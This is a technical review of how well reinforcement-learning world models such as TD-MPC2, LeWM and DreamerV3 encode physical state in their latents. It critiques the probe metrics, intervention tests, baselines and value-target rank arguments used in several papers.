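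A readout can extrapolate badly even from a perfect latent. Suppose one latent number equals the velocity $v$, and one lifted number is $\tanh v$. Between $v = 2$ and $v = 3$, the lifted number rises only from 0.964 to 0.995. A straight line through those two points predicts 0.90 for a pendulum at rest, where the true value is 0.

### The Fréchet skill score

Francisco and colleagues compare whole paths, using the discrete Fréchet distance. Picture a person walking along the true path $P$ and a dog along the predicted path $Q$. Either can pause, but neither can turn back. The distance is the shortest leash that lets both reach the end:

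$$d_F(P, Q) = \min_{\text{pairings}}\; \max_{(i,j)}\; \|p_i - q_j\|$$

Here a pairing is one way of timing the two walks, and each $(i,j)$ is a pair of points that the person and dog occupy at the same time. If the true positions are 0, 1, 2, 2 and the predicted ones are 0, 0, 1, 2, the prediction is wrong by 1 at two of the four steps, but the Fréchet distance is 0 because the person can wait at the start for the dog.

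The skill score divides the distance by how far the real pendulum moved, summing over all test windows $w$:

$$\text{FSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_w d_F(\hat\tau_w, \tau_w)}{\sum_w \max_t \|\tau_{w,t} - \tau_{w,0}\|}$$

Here $\tau_w$ is the true path and $\hat\tau_w$ is the decoded one. A score of 1 is a perfect match, 0.6 means an error of 40% of the movement, and a negative score means an error larger than the movement.

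A delayed trajectory can still score high, so Francisco and colleagues treat a high score as evidence of consistent trajectories, not of a recovered equation. However, a pendulum that swings too slowly can lower the score. The lifted observation depends on velocity, so a slower pendulum passes through different observations rather than the same ones later.

### Four baselines

The real simulator scores 1, which is the ceiling, and the floor is the best score among four baselines that do not model the physics. The memoriser finds the stored observation closest to the current one, returns the observation that followed it, and repeats the lookup from there. The inverse memoriser does the lookup in the latent space of an autoencoder and decodes the result. The third baseline is an untrained TD-MPC2 network with random weights, and the fourth predicts no motion.

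These are the average scores for TD-MPC2's baseline setting, which has a latent of 512 numbers and unrolls three steps in training:

| Predictor | 5 steps | 10 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True simulator | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained TD-MPC2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| Memoriser | 0.47 | 0.28 | −0.61 |
| Inverse memoriser | 0.30 | 0.06 | −0.78 |
| Untrained TD-MPC2 | −5.71 | −3.67 | −3.01 |
| No motion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

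With TD-MPC2's usual settings, one model step on this pendulum lasts 0.04 seconds, so 25 steps are one second.

The untrained model's encoder and dynamics network are both random, so after one step the latent could be almost anything. The model's scores therefore do not show that its encoder lacks information about the pendulum. Decoding the untrained encoder's output for each real observation would test the encoder alone.

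The comparison with the memoriser probably favours TD-MPC2. Francisco and colleagues split the replay buffer after training, let the memoriser search 25% of it, and score every predictor on the other 75%. The agent appears to have trained on the whole buffer, including the test motions. It could therefore beat the memoriser by memorising its training data, without learning the physics. Scoring both on new episodes would remove this advantage.

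### Results in seven settings

Besides the baseline, Francisco and colleagues tried six settings that each change only the number of steps unrolled in training, the size of the latent, or the strength of data augmentation. They trained five agents per setting. An asterisk marks a significant lead over the floor after correcting for 21 tests. The floor is 0 at 25 steps.

| Setting | 5 steps | Floor | 10 steps | Floor | 25 steps |
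|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60* | 0.47 | 0.58* | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| Unroll 1 step | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.54* | 0.30 | −0.42 |
| Unroll 5 steps | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.52* | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Latent of 128 | 0.74* | 0.48 | 0.64* | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| Latent of 1,024 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.58* | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| No augmentation | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Strong augmentation | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.38* | 0.11 | −0.56 |

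(The paper's main table gives −0.171 for no augmentation at 25 steps, but the five agents' scores average −0.017.)

The agents' lead is clearest at 10 steps, partly because the memoriser does well over shorter distances. The lead at 10 steps is significant in every setting except one, and the exception is due to a single agent that scored −0.105 against a floor of 0.288. The other 34 agents all scored above their floors.

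No setting significantly beats the floor at 25 steps. Because this floor is the prediction of no motion, which scores 0 by definition, Francisco and colleagues draw no conclusion from that result. In their scores for individual agents, all 35 agents beat the memoriser. The decoded path after one second is therefore more accurate than a lookup, but on average it is about as far from the true path as a prediction of no motion.

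Unrolling more steps in training seems to help at this distance. The average score rises from −0.42 with one step to −0.01 with three and 0.07 with five. The gap between one and five steps is about four standard errors. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz et al., 2026) reports a similar effect in a world model that learns from images without rewards. Training one version on 20 steps instead of one raised the $R^2$ of its latent predictions for a pendulum one second ahead from 59% to 90%.

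### Simulators with the wrong physics

To put the scores in context, Francisco and colleagues ran simulators with altered coefficients. Each coefficient $c_i$ in the pendulum's equation becomes

$$c_i' = c_i \exp(\eta_i\, \varepsilon\, u_i), \qquad \eta = (2, 1, 1), \quad \|u\| = 1$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the change, the direction $u$ divides it among gravity, damping and torque, and $\eta$ doubles the exponent for gravity. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, gravity changes by at most about 10%. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it can be up to 2.7 times too strong or too weak. At 10 steps, the averages for the baseline setting were:

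| Size of the change, $\varepsilon$ | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.945 | 0.896 | 0.810 | 0.589 |

The trained agents' value of 0.577 is closest to that of the simulator with the most distorted physics. Francisco and colleagues warn that such a match does not mean an agent has recovered a corresponding fraction of the dynamics.

The altered simulators start from the exact state, whereas TD-MPC2's score also includes any error in its encoder and in the linear readout, so its dynamics network could be better than the match suggests. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) showed how much the starting point matters by combining an exact CartPole simulator with a slightly noisy encoder. The simulator amplified the small initial errors, and its predictions became inaccurate although its physics was perfect. TD-MPC2's dynamics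 network could also be worse than the match suggests, because an altered simulator still obeys a pendulum's equation, while a neural network with the same score may not obey any.

A more direct measurement would apply the readout to the encoded latents of the real observations in each test window. If the resulting paths also scored around 0.6, most of the error at 10 steps would come from the encoder or the readout. Francisco and colleagues don't report this score.

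### Changing the latent

A model that has learned the physics should also respond correctly to a change of state. If an edit to the latent makes the imagined pendulum spin faster, the decoded path should change in the same way as the simulator's path when the simulator starts from the faster state. Zhang's experiment on IRIS lacked this comparison with the real environment.

Francisco and colleagues edit the latent only along directions in which the encoder responds to the pendulum's state. They find these from the encoder's Jacobian, a table of how much each latent number changes when each state variable changes slightly. PCA on the Jacobians gives a subspace $S$, the smallest set of components that explains at least 99% of their variance. They then take a state outside the training data and patch its component in $S$ into the latent before unrolling. They give no formula for the patch,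 but the natural reading is

$$z' = z + P_S(z^* - z)$$

where $z$ is the original latent, $z^*$ is the latent of the new state, and $P_S$ is the projection onto $S$. If the edit changes the decoded prediction by $\Delta\hat y_k$ after $k$ steps and the simulator's observation by $\Delta y_k$, the relative error is

$$\text{RelErr}_k = \frac{\|\Delta\hat y_k - \Delta y_k\|}{\|\Delta y_k\| + \delta}$$

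The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. Leaving it aside, some possible responses would give these errors:

| Model's response | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0 |
| None | 1 |
| Right direction, twice the size | 1 |
| Right size, at right angles to the true response | 1.41 |
| Right size, opposite direction | 2 |

In the baseline setting, the average error was 1.00 at 5 steps, 1.61 at 10 and 2.09 at 25. Across all seven settings, it ranged from 0.84 to 1.05 at 5 steps, from 1.29 to 1.61 at 10, and from 1.73 to 2.27 at 25. At 10 and 25 steps, predicting no response would have been more accurate in every setting. Francisco and colleagues write that the error usually exceeds 1 at all three distances, but at 5 steps it is below 1 in four of the seven settings.

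An error of 1.61 could come from a response in the right direction but 2.6 times as large as it should be, or from a response of moderate size in an unrelated direction. Reporting size and direction separately would distinguish these cases. Because the error is divided by the simulator's response, the averages may also depend heavily on a few edits to which the simulator hardly responds.

Agents with good path scores do not tend to have good responses. The agents without augmentation have the lowest relative error at all three distances, although their path scores at 5 and 10 steps are among the worst.

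### Where the errors could come from

The chosen subspace may miss part of what the dynamics network uses. A pendulum's state has two variables, angle and velocity, so its latents form a surface in a 512-dimensional space. If that surface curves, a flat subspace can't match it everywhere, and the patched latent mixes part of the new state with part of the old one. Even directions that explain less than 1% of the variance could affect the next prediction.

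The edit may also produce a latent that no observation would give. In Hansen and colleagues' SimNorm, the numbers in each group always sum to one, so small changes in the encoder's output sum to zero within each group, as do all directions in $S$. The edited groups therefore still sum to one, but some of their numbers can be negative, which never happens in the dynamics network's training data. The new states are also outside the training data, so a model could fail on them even without the edit. Encoding such a state directly and unrolling from there would show how much of the error comes from the edit.

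A nonlinear encoding would hurt both tests, because a linear readout can't decode it properly. The argument for a linear map is that, in theory, some world models recover the true state up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). But the theory requires enough variation in every direction, which Schmidt and colleagues do not expect in systems without noise, such as this pendulum. They trained models on 71 simulated chaotic systems and fitted affine maps from the latents to the true states. With neural-network dynamics, the median $R^2$ was about 0.8 without noise and 0.98 with the most noise. The guarantee is even less likely to apply to TD-MPC2, which has a different loss.

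Nonlinearity alone is a poor explanation for the drop between 10 and 25 steps. If the dynamics network were accurate, the unrolled latents would match the encoded ones, and the readout would make the same errors on both. There is no obvious reason for those errors to grow so much after 10 steps. In the intervention test, the response is already poor at 5 steps, even though the readout is working close to the fast states on which it was fitted, at least at first.

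Inaccurate dynamics are therefore the likeliest reason for the drop at 25 steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured TD-MPC2's dynamics without any readout, by comparing unrolled latents with encoded ones:

$$\text{LRC}(k) = R^2\big(h(o_{t+k}),\, \hat z_{t+k}\big)$$

They call this latent rollout consistency. For agents that learned CartPole from its state variables, it was 97% after 10 steps and 83% after 30. For agents that learned from images, it was only 30% after 10 steps but rose to 81% when the encoder also received the true velocities. So TD-MPC2 can learn fairly accurate dynamics when it observes the state directly.

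The agents of Francisco and colleagues fall in between, since the lift includes the velocity but scrambles it. Scrambling alone can make a world model perform worse. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed CartPole's state through up to three random layers that lose no information. They tested LeWM, a world model trained without rewards, and its predictions and rewards got worse with each added layer. Francisco and colleagues trained no agents on the pendulum's original three numbers, so part of what looks like a weakness of TD-MPC2 may come from the lift.

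They also suggest, based on the scores at 25 steps, that their agents failed to learn the swing-up task, but they report no rewards. Poor long-range predictions are weak evidence of poor control. Schmidt and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 from images and recorded an average reward of 911 out of 1,000 on the pendulum, the highest of any method they tested. Yet its one-second latent predictions had an $R^2$ of only 15.5% over three tasks, including the pendulum. TD-MPC2 can perform well with such a model because it plans only three steps ahead, or 0.12 seconds on the pendulum, and relies on its value network to estimate the rewards after that.

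## TD-MPC2 on a running cheetah: probe readouts of predicted states

The cheetah in the DeepMind Control Suite is a flat, two-legged robot with six motorised joints. Its observation has 17 variables (eight positions and angles and nine velocities), whereas a pendulum's state has only two. The cheetah earns more reward the faster it runs, up to 1,000 per episode. In the preprint *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, Vakalis tested how well TD-MPC2 predicts the cheetah's state five steps ahead. Unlike the interventions on the pendulum, this test does not change the latents.

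### Comparing a prediction with what happened

Vakalis starts from the gap introduced earlier, the difference between a readout $\phi$ of the unrolled latent and the same readout of the encoded latent, divided by the readout's standard deviation $\sigma_\phi$. Here the dynamics network runs for five steps, with the actions that the agent really took. Over a set $F$ of readouts and $N$ test moments, the root mean square of the gap is

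$$E_F = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|F|\,N}\sum_{\phi \in F}\sum_{t} \left(\frac{\phi(\hat z_{t+5}) - \phi(z_{t+5})}{\sigma_\phi}\right)^2}$$

Vakalis calls $E_F$ the operator error, because the dynamics network acts as an operator that moves the latent forward in time.

A model that always predicted the average readout would have an error of 1. Two unrelated readouts with the same mean and spread would typically differ by $\sqrt 2$, about 1.41, because the variances of independent quantities add. An error of 0.3 means the prediction leaves $0.3^2$, or 9%, of the variance unexplained.

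The meaning of a low error depends on the readouts in $F$, and Vakalis uses two sets. The first contains the agent's own reward and value predictions, plus the 16 directions in latent space along which the encoded latents vary most, found by PCA. The second contains ridge probes for the cheetah's real observation and reward.

Only the ridge probes concern physical variables. The 16 directions need not match any joint angle or speed, so a model could predict all 16 perfectly even if its latent lacked some physical variable.

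### Five released checkpoints

Hansen and colleagues trained versions of TD-MPC2 on recorded data from 80 tasks at once. Each network in these models also receives a learned vector that identifies the task. They released the models in five sizes, and Vakalis ran all five on the cheetah. The operator errors here use the 16 latent directions, the predicted reward and the predicted value:

| Parameters | Return | Operator error | Reward error | Value error |
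|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.3 | 0.91 | 0.042 | 2.66 |
| 5 million | 26.1 | 0.30 | 0.028 | 1.33 |
| 19 million | 91.5 | 0.28 | 0.053 | 2.80 |
| 48 million | 43.9 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 2.70 |
| 317 million | 0.9 | 2.62 | 0.091 | 6.78 |
| Rank correlation with return | | −0.90 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

The value error is the raw difference between the values the agent assigns to the unrolled latent and the encoded latent. It is within about 1% of the Bellman residual, which Vakalis uses as the main measure of value equivalence.

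A rank correlation of −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher return. The operator error comes close, at −0.90, with only the 5 and 48 million parameter models in the wrong order. But five models provide limited evidence. If error were unrelated to return, a correlation of −0.90 or stronger would still appear in 5 of the 120 possible orderings, about 4% of the time. Vakalis gives a confidence interval of −0.90 to −0.70, but it comes from resampling the test moments, not the models. It shows that the errors of these five models are measured precisely, but it isn't evidence that a sixth model would fit the pattern.

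All five models are also bad at running. The best reaches 9% of the maximum return, while the TD-MPC agents that Matthies and colleagues trained from images averaged 561 on the same task. The sweep therefore can't show whether the operator error distinguishes good agents from excellent ones.

Vakalis does not explain the low returns. Hansen and colleagues note that their code does not support evaluating a multitask model on a single task, so a custom evaluation could conceivably contain an error. A general fault is unlikely, though, because the 317-million-parameter model does well on four related tasks, scoring about 800 to 930 on walking with a two-legged robot and reaching with a simple arm. Its operator error on the four tasks is also low. When Vakalis pools results across all these tasks and model sizes, the correlation between operator error and return weakens to −0.49.

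### Whether reward and value errors miss the failure

Vakalis argues that the usual checks on reward and value can miss a failure that the operator error detects. The table only partly supports this. The largest model has the highest error on every measure, and its value error is 2.4 times the next highest, so checking the values would have raised suspicion.

The reward error of 0.091 is also a cause for concern. A return of 0.9 means that the agent earned about 0.001 per simulated step on average. If the test moments came from that agent's own runs, always predicting zero would have been far more accurate than the model.

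The raw errors fail to rank the other four models. Among these, models with higher returns tend to have larger value errors, probably because a faster agent has larger rewards and values to predict. The operator error avoids this problem by dividing each error by the spread of its quantity.

The same division makes the reward and value errors track return well. Once divided, the reward error has a rank correlation of −0.90 with return, the same as the operator error. The reward and value errors together reach −1.00, a perfect ranking. Vakalis acknowledges in the appendix that the operator error's advantage in this sweep is "largely a normalization effect". The sweep therefore gives no evidence that predicting the latent's geometry matters for planning beyond predicting reward and value.

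The normalised errors may also depend on how well the cheetah runs. The model with 19 million parameters has larger raw reward and value errors than the three models with 1, 5 and 48 million, but the lowest combined error after normalisation. This is possible only if its rewards or values vary more than theirs. A cheetah that runs produces a wider range of rewards than one that barely moves, so if Vakalis tested each model on its own runs, models that control the cheetah well would get lower normalised errors even if all the models were equally accurate. The 16 latent directions could have the same problem, since a cheetah that barely moves also passes through fewer poses. Testing all five models on one fixed set of recorded runs would remove most of this effect.

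### LeWorldModel, trained without reward

The ridge probes let Vakalis compare TD-MPC2 with a model that has no reward or value network. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, introduced this model, LeWM for short, which Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested on CartPole. It learns from recorded images and actions, without rewards, and turns each image into a latent of 192 numbers. Its loss has two terms:

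$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The first term resembles TD-MPC2's consistency loss without the stop-gradient. The second term keeps the encoder from giving every image the same latent. It projects a batch of latents $Z$ onto 1,024 random directions and penalises the encoder if the projected values do not follow a bell curve. To spread its latents out, the encoder has to use features that vary between images, whether or not any reward depends on them.

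Vakalis trained three LeWM models on images of the cheetah and fitted the same kind of probes to them and to a released TD-MPC2 agent trained only on this task. The test used 1,552 moments from 16 held-out episodes. These are the operator errors on the observation and reward:

| Predictor | LeWM | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with linear probes | 0.384 | 0.840 |
| The model, with nonlinear probes | 0.494 | 0.997 |
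| No change over five steps | 1.33 | 1.40 |
| Always the average readout | 1 | 1 |

(The last row follows from the definition of the error. The nonlinear probes had one hidden layer of 64 units.)

Vakalis compares both models with a baseline that predicts no change, and both beat it easily. That baseline is weak for a running robot. Its error for TD-MPC2 is 1.40, close to the 1.41 expected for unrelated readouts, so the cheetah's pose and speed after five steps are nearly unrelated to their starting values. Predicting the average readout is a harder baseline to beat. Relative to that baseline, the models' predictions with linear probes account for about 29% of the variance for TD-MPC2 and about 85% for LeWM. With nonlinear probes, TD-MPC2 does no better than a constant guess.

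The three LeWM models' scores differed by less than 0.02, and a multitask version of TD-MPC2 scored 0.833, almost the same as the single-task agent. Chance and multitask training are therefore unlikely to explain the gap. Vakalis draws no general conclusion from two models and one task.

### What the two models received

Maes and colleagues designed LeWM to learn from images, but the TD-MPC2 agent almost certainly received the cheetah's 17 state numbers directly. Hansen and colleagues list only ten image-based tasks, separate from their 104 main tasks, and their code accepts images only through an option added in December 2023. Receiving the state directly might have helped TD-MPC2, since its input already contained the numbers that the probes try to recover.

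It could also help LeWM. A single image does not show how fast a leg is moving, so a velocity probe on LeWM's latent would have to rely on pose features that tend to accompany velocity, such as the phase of the stride. The operator error compares two readouts with each other, not with the true velocity. LeWM would therefore have a low error if it predicted the pose correctly, while TD-MPC2 would have to predict the velocity itself.

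To limit this effect, Vakalis repeated the linear comparison on only the seven variables that the probes could read from both models' encoded latents with an $R^2$ of at least 0.7. LeWM's error was 40% of TD-MPC2's on these seven, compared with 46% on all the variables, so badly read variables do not account for LeWM's lead.

The paper does not name the seven variables or report the $R^2$ of each one, so readers cannot tell which parts of the cheetah's state TD-MPC2's encoder keeps in a linear form. The published results show only that at least seven variables are fairly easy to read from its encoded latents. The other variables failed the test for at least one of the models, which may have been LeWM if those variables were mostly velocities. The seven good scores also do not establish that TD-MPC2 learned to encode these variables, because Vakalis reports no scores for an untrained encoder.

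LeWM also covers the five steps in one jump, as it was trained to do, while TD-MPC2 has to apply its dynamics network five times. Vakalis describes five steps as each model's native planning step, but TD-MPC2 by default trains and plans over only three. Vakalis reports that the gap remained after controlling for the way the models predict. LeWM may have a further advantage if the 16 test episodes came from the same collection as its training data, since the TD-MPC2 agent learned from its own experience.

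### Accurate latents and inaccurate joint angles

In the checkpoint sweep, three of the five multitask models had operator errors between 0.28 and 0.36 on the latent's main directions, reward and value. When Vakalis instead used probes for the real observation, a multitask model had an error of 0.833. The paper does not give that model's size, but if it was one of those three, its dynamics network predicts the latent's main directions much better than the cheetah's physical variables.

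The consistency loss could produce this difference. Suppose one direction of the latent has a standard deviation of 10 and the model predicts it with a typical error of 1. Another has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model fails to predict it at all, for an error of 0.1. The first direction adds 1 to the loss and the second only 0.01, so predicting the second better would barely reduce the loss. If a joint's velocity is stored along the second direction, a probe can still find it in the encoded latent, especially since Vakalis rescales every latent number to the same spread before fitting. The probe can't find it in the unrolled latent, because the model didn't predict it.

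Other explanations are possible. The sweep and the probe comparison used different test moments, and the held-out episodes may have been harder for TD-MPC2. The probes also learned only from encoded latents, so they may be less accurate on unrolled ones. Nonlinear probes are probably more sensitive to this mismatch, which would fit the rise in both models' errors when Vakalis switched to them.

### Grippers, blocks and other objects

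Unlike running on flat ground, robot-arm tasks also depend on the positions of objects. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) fits a linear map from the latents of released TD-MPC2 agents to seven numbers: the 3D position of the robot's hand, the state of its gripper and the 3D position of an object. The map's typical error is 1.5 centimetres in a pushing task and 0.9 centimetres in a task with a peg.

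An error of 1.5 centimetres would give an $R^2$ of 0.98 for a position with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, but only 0.44 for one with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. The agents probably received these positions as input, because Hansen and colleagues' code supports image observations only for the DeepMind Control Suite. If so, reading the positions out of the encoded latents mainly confirms that the encoder preserves them.

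The map is more useful for testing the dynamics network. The study changes the first action of a sequence slightly, leaves the later actions as they were, and follows the result for up to 15 steps in the simulator and in the model. Because the map $g(z) = Wz + b$ is linear, the predicted effect of the change is

$$g(\hat z') - g(\hat z) = W(\hat z' - \hat z)$$

where $\hat z'$ is the unrolled latent after the changed action. The constant $b$ cancels, and so does any error that shifts both readouts equally. Changing an action also avoids the main weakness of the pendulum interventions, which could produce latents that no observation would give.

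Images are a stricter test of an encoder, because it has to work out the positions for itself. Maes and colleagues probed LeWM's latents in Push-T, the task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block:

| Variable | Correlation, linear probe | Correlation, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the disc | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Position of the block | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Angle of the block | 0.902 | 0.990 |

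A decoder that had no influence on the model could also reconstruct the scene from a single latent. These results show that predicting the next latent can make an encoder keep the physical state without reward, provided something stops the latents from collapsing. TD-MPC2's consistency loss might have a similar effect, but the result may not carry over because TD-MPC2 has no term like SIGReg to keep its latents varied.

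LeWM's latent seems to give less weight to an object's colour than to its position. In three environments, Maes and colleagues moved an object to a random place partway through a recording, and the model's prediction error jumped. When they changed an object's colour instead, the error rose less, and the rise was not statistically significant. If the latent gave much weight to colour, the unexpected change should have caused a larger error.

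### TC-WM's versions of TD-MPC2 and MuZero

*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) appears to probe both TD-MPC2 and MuZero for physical variables. It presents TC-WM, a world model that compresses the output of DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, into a small latent and aligns part of that latent with the robot's joint positions and velocities. Fu and colleagues compare TC-WM with several other methods on tasks in which a robot arm lifts a block or moves a can. They use linear probes to predict the robot's state, the object's position and orientation, and information about the goal, and report that TC-WM's latent gives the most accurate readouts.

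Fu and colleagues' baselines differ too much from the original algorithms to show what those algorithms encode. Their version of TD-MPC2 trains a decoder jointly with the model, so the reconstruction error changes the latent. Their version of MuZero uses the frozen DINOv2 network as most of its encoder and has no reward loss, value loss or tree search. It learns from a consistency loss and from imitating recorded actions. Schrittwieser and colleagues' original MuZero loss has no consistency term, although Fu and colleagues describe it as having one. Probing Fu and colleagues' version therefore tests DINOv2's features and the consistency loss more than anything that MuZero learns from rewards and values.

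TC-WM also leads partly because it receives the robot's joint state as input and trains part of its latent to match that state. Even so, in the lifting task, a probe on the 64 latent numbers aligned with the joint state predicts it with an $R^2$ of only 0.59, compared with 0.53 without the alignment loss. A probe on the other 192 numbers reaches 0.68. Fu and colleagues averaged the latent over all parts of the image before probing, which may have removed some of the information.

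None of these probes covers contacts, such as whether a foot is touching the ground or a gripper is holding a block. Contacts would be a revealing test because they change motion abruptly. A model that predicts the cheetah's pose well in mid-stride could still predict the wrong moment for a foot to land, and the joint velocities it predicts after that would be wrong too.

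## How many state variables a value target puts into a latent

The cheetah probes can't show which loss put a variable into TD-MPC2's latent, because the reward, value and consistency losses all train the encoder at once. In *The Rank-One Corner*, an earlier version of *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) isolated the effect of value targets in an artificial environment. Vakalis chose the environment's variables, and so could control how many of them the targets depended on.

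### Four variables and a distractor

The environment has four slowly changing variables. A fixed formula combines them with a distractor that varies much more to produce 64 by 64 images. A linear probe can read the four variables from the image with an $R^2$ of about 0.85, so if a latent lacks them, the model has lost information that was in its input.

The model was a version of DreamerV3, so it learned by reconstructing the images. Its latent combines a recurrent state, which carries information from frame to frame, with a stochastic part $z$, which the model samples at each step. Vakalis added an output network, or head, that predicted a target from $z$ alone, then froze the trained model and fitted ridge probes to $z$. In an earlier attempt, the head also took the recurrent state as input, so the model kept the variables there and the probes of $z$ missed them.

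With reconstruction alone, $z$ held almost no information about the four variables, because reconstructing the distractor reduces the image error far more. When the head had to predict all four, Vakalis raised the probes' $R^2$ from 0.55 to 0.88 by increasing the weight on this target. Shuffling the targets among the training examples lowered $R^2$ to −0.04, although the distractor could still be decoded from $z$. The model therefore stored the variables because the targets depended on them, not just because it had an extra head.

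### Supervision rank

Let $L$ be the vector of true variables, with covariance matrix $\Sigma_L$, and let each target be a weighted sum of them. If the columns of a matrix $U$ hold the weights, the targets are $Y = U^\top L$. The supervision rank is

$$r_{\text{sup}} = \mathrm{rank}\left(U^\top \Sigma_L U\right)$$

The matrix in brackets is the covariance of the targets, so its rank is the number of targets left after removing those that are weighted sums of the others.

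Take two independent variables with a variance of 1. The targets $L_1 + L_2$ and $2L_1 + 2L_2$ have the covariance matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 4 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has determinant $16 - 16 = 0$ because the second target is twice the first, so the supervision rank is 1. If $L_1 - L_2$ replaces the second target, the matrix has 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and the rank is 2. Half the sum of these two targets is $L_1$ and half their difference is $L_2$, so a latent that predicts both targets must determine both variables.

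A latent that holds only $L_1 + L_2$ can't distinguish the state (1, 0) from (0, 1). The best estimate of either variable is half the sum, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.5 for each, so intermediate probe scores on two variables can come from a single stored number.

If the head is linear, the best prediction of $Y$ uses at most $r_{\text{sup}}$ directions of the latent, however wide the latent is. This limits only what the target requires. Other variables can still enter the latent for other reasons, so Vakalis had to check by experiment that they did not.

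### One target against four

Vakalis first compared training on a value target, a single number aligned with the task, to training on all four variables. Probes recovered the variables with an $R^2$ of 0.10 with the value target and 0.765 when all four variables were the target.

Much of this gap is expected with a single target, because a latent that held one of four equally variable directions perfectly would score only 0.25. The probes recovered the target with an $R^2$ of 0.49, and a quarter of that is about 0.12, close to the measured 0.10. So the model learned only about half of the target's variance and hardly anything else. The probes recovered a control target built from the distractor much better (0.87), but training on that target didn't put the four variables into the latent either.

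The two targets also used different kinds of head, so the comparison does not isolate the number of targets. Vakalis then varied that number from one to four, first with an ordinary regression head and then with the model's own value head:

| Independent targets | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables recovered, regression head | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total $R^2$, value head | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
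| Highest $R^2$ possible with that many directions | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

(The last row assumes that the four variables are uncorrelated and vary equally.)

With the regression head, the probes scored about 0.8 on every variable in the target and about −0.05 on every other variable, so the count hardly depends on the threshold. The value head gave the same count on average, but the scores were less clearly separated. In one run with two targets, a third variable scored 0.026, just over the threshold of about 0.025. Each setting had only two or three runs.

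Giving a single target 4.5 times the weight raised the score of its own variable from 0.84 to 0.92 but added no other variable to the latent. This control matched the weights but not the training signal, since the gradient was still less than a quarter as large as with four targets. Still, if a stronger signal were enough to add a second variable, one would expect that variable's score to rise at least slightly.

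### Variables that need no value target

The number of value targets does not determine how many state variables the latent contains when the model can easily learn those variables in another way. In a second environment, a control task, a single frame is enough to recover all four variables almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998). Vakalis trained one model with a single reward, one with several value functions and one on reconstruction without reward. All three latents contained the four variables, and the first two models earned the same return.

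A value error changes the encoder only if better latents would reduce it. Once reconstruction has put a variable into the latent, the value head can read it, so value targets add nothing more about that variable. Vakalis proposes, as an untested hypothesis, that the number of state variables in the latent equals the number of independent directions that reconstruction and the value targets supply together. If reconstruction supplies $L_1$, a target of $L_1$ adds nothing, but a target of $L_1 + L_2$ adds $L_2$, because subtracting $L_1$ from the sum leaves $L_2$.

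### How MuZero and TD-MPC differ from the test model

MuZero and TD-MPC have no reconstruction loss to put visible variables into their latents, but they also have no loss that fills the latent with a distractor. In Vakalis's main comparison, $z$ consisted of only four categorical variables, and the distractor competed for that space. TD-MPC2's latent has spare capacity, so variables on which no target depends could survive from the untrained encoder. MuZero on Atari is closer to Vakalis's comparison because it compresses observations heavily.

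Real value functions are also nonlinear, which makes the count harder to apply. MountainCar's value depends on both position and velocity. The latent needs to hold only the resulting number if the encoder does the whole calculation, but it has to hold the inputs if the value network does part of it. The value loss doesn't determine how the two networks split the calculation.

Predicting several steps puts more into the latent. Suppose a car's reward equals its position $x$, and its velocity $v$ moves it to $x + v$ at the next step. The present reward depends on $x$ alone. With the next reward as a second target, and independent variables of variance 1, the covariance matrix of the targets is

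$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is 1, so the supervision rank is 2. The latent must include the velocity even though no reward depends on it directly.

Policy targets can separate states that have equal values. In a corridor of five cells with the goal in the middle, cells 2 and 4 both have a value of 1, but the agent has to move right from cell 2 and left from cell 4. MuZero's policy loss distinguishes these cells. TD-MPC's value network does too, because it scores each action. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) found in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* that a value-based agent and a policy-based agent learned to ignore different symmetries of the same navigation task, even when they performed equally well. MuZero trains on both kinds of target, so results for an agent that learns only values may not carry over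 to it.

The number of targets can be large. Guei and colleagues' Go agent chose among 82 moves (81 points and a pass), so each position supplied 81 free policy numbers and one value. The encoded latent and five unrolled ones therefore had 492 targets in total. Many of these vary together, so the supervision rank is probably much lower, but it can exceed one.

The value target also changes as the agent's policy improves. The latent may keep variables that an earlier policy's values depended on, even though the loss no longer requires them. Training on many tasks should have a similar effect. However, the encoder in TD-MPC2's multitask models receives the current task as input, so it can drop variables that task doesn't need.

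### When rewards determine the state

*Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proved that one scalar target can recover a state of several dimensions. The proof concerns a classical control problem in which the state moves linearly with Gaussian noise and the cost is quadratic in the state and the action. The first part of the work, by Tian, Zhang and Tedrake (2022), covered tasks of fixed length. The second part adds a method modelled on MuZero.

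The encoder multiplies a vector $h$ of recent observations and actions by a matrix $M$, and the squared length of the latent, plus a constant, must match the cost summed over several steps:

$$\|Mh\|^2 = h^\top N h, \qquad N = M^\top M$$

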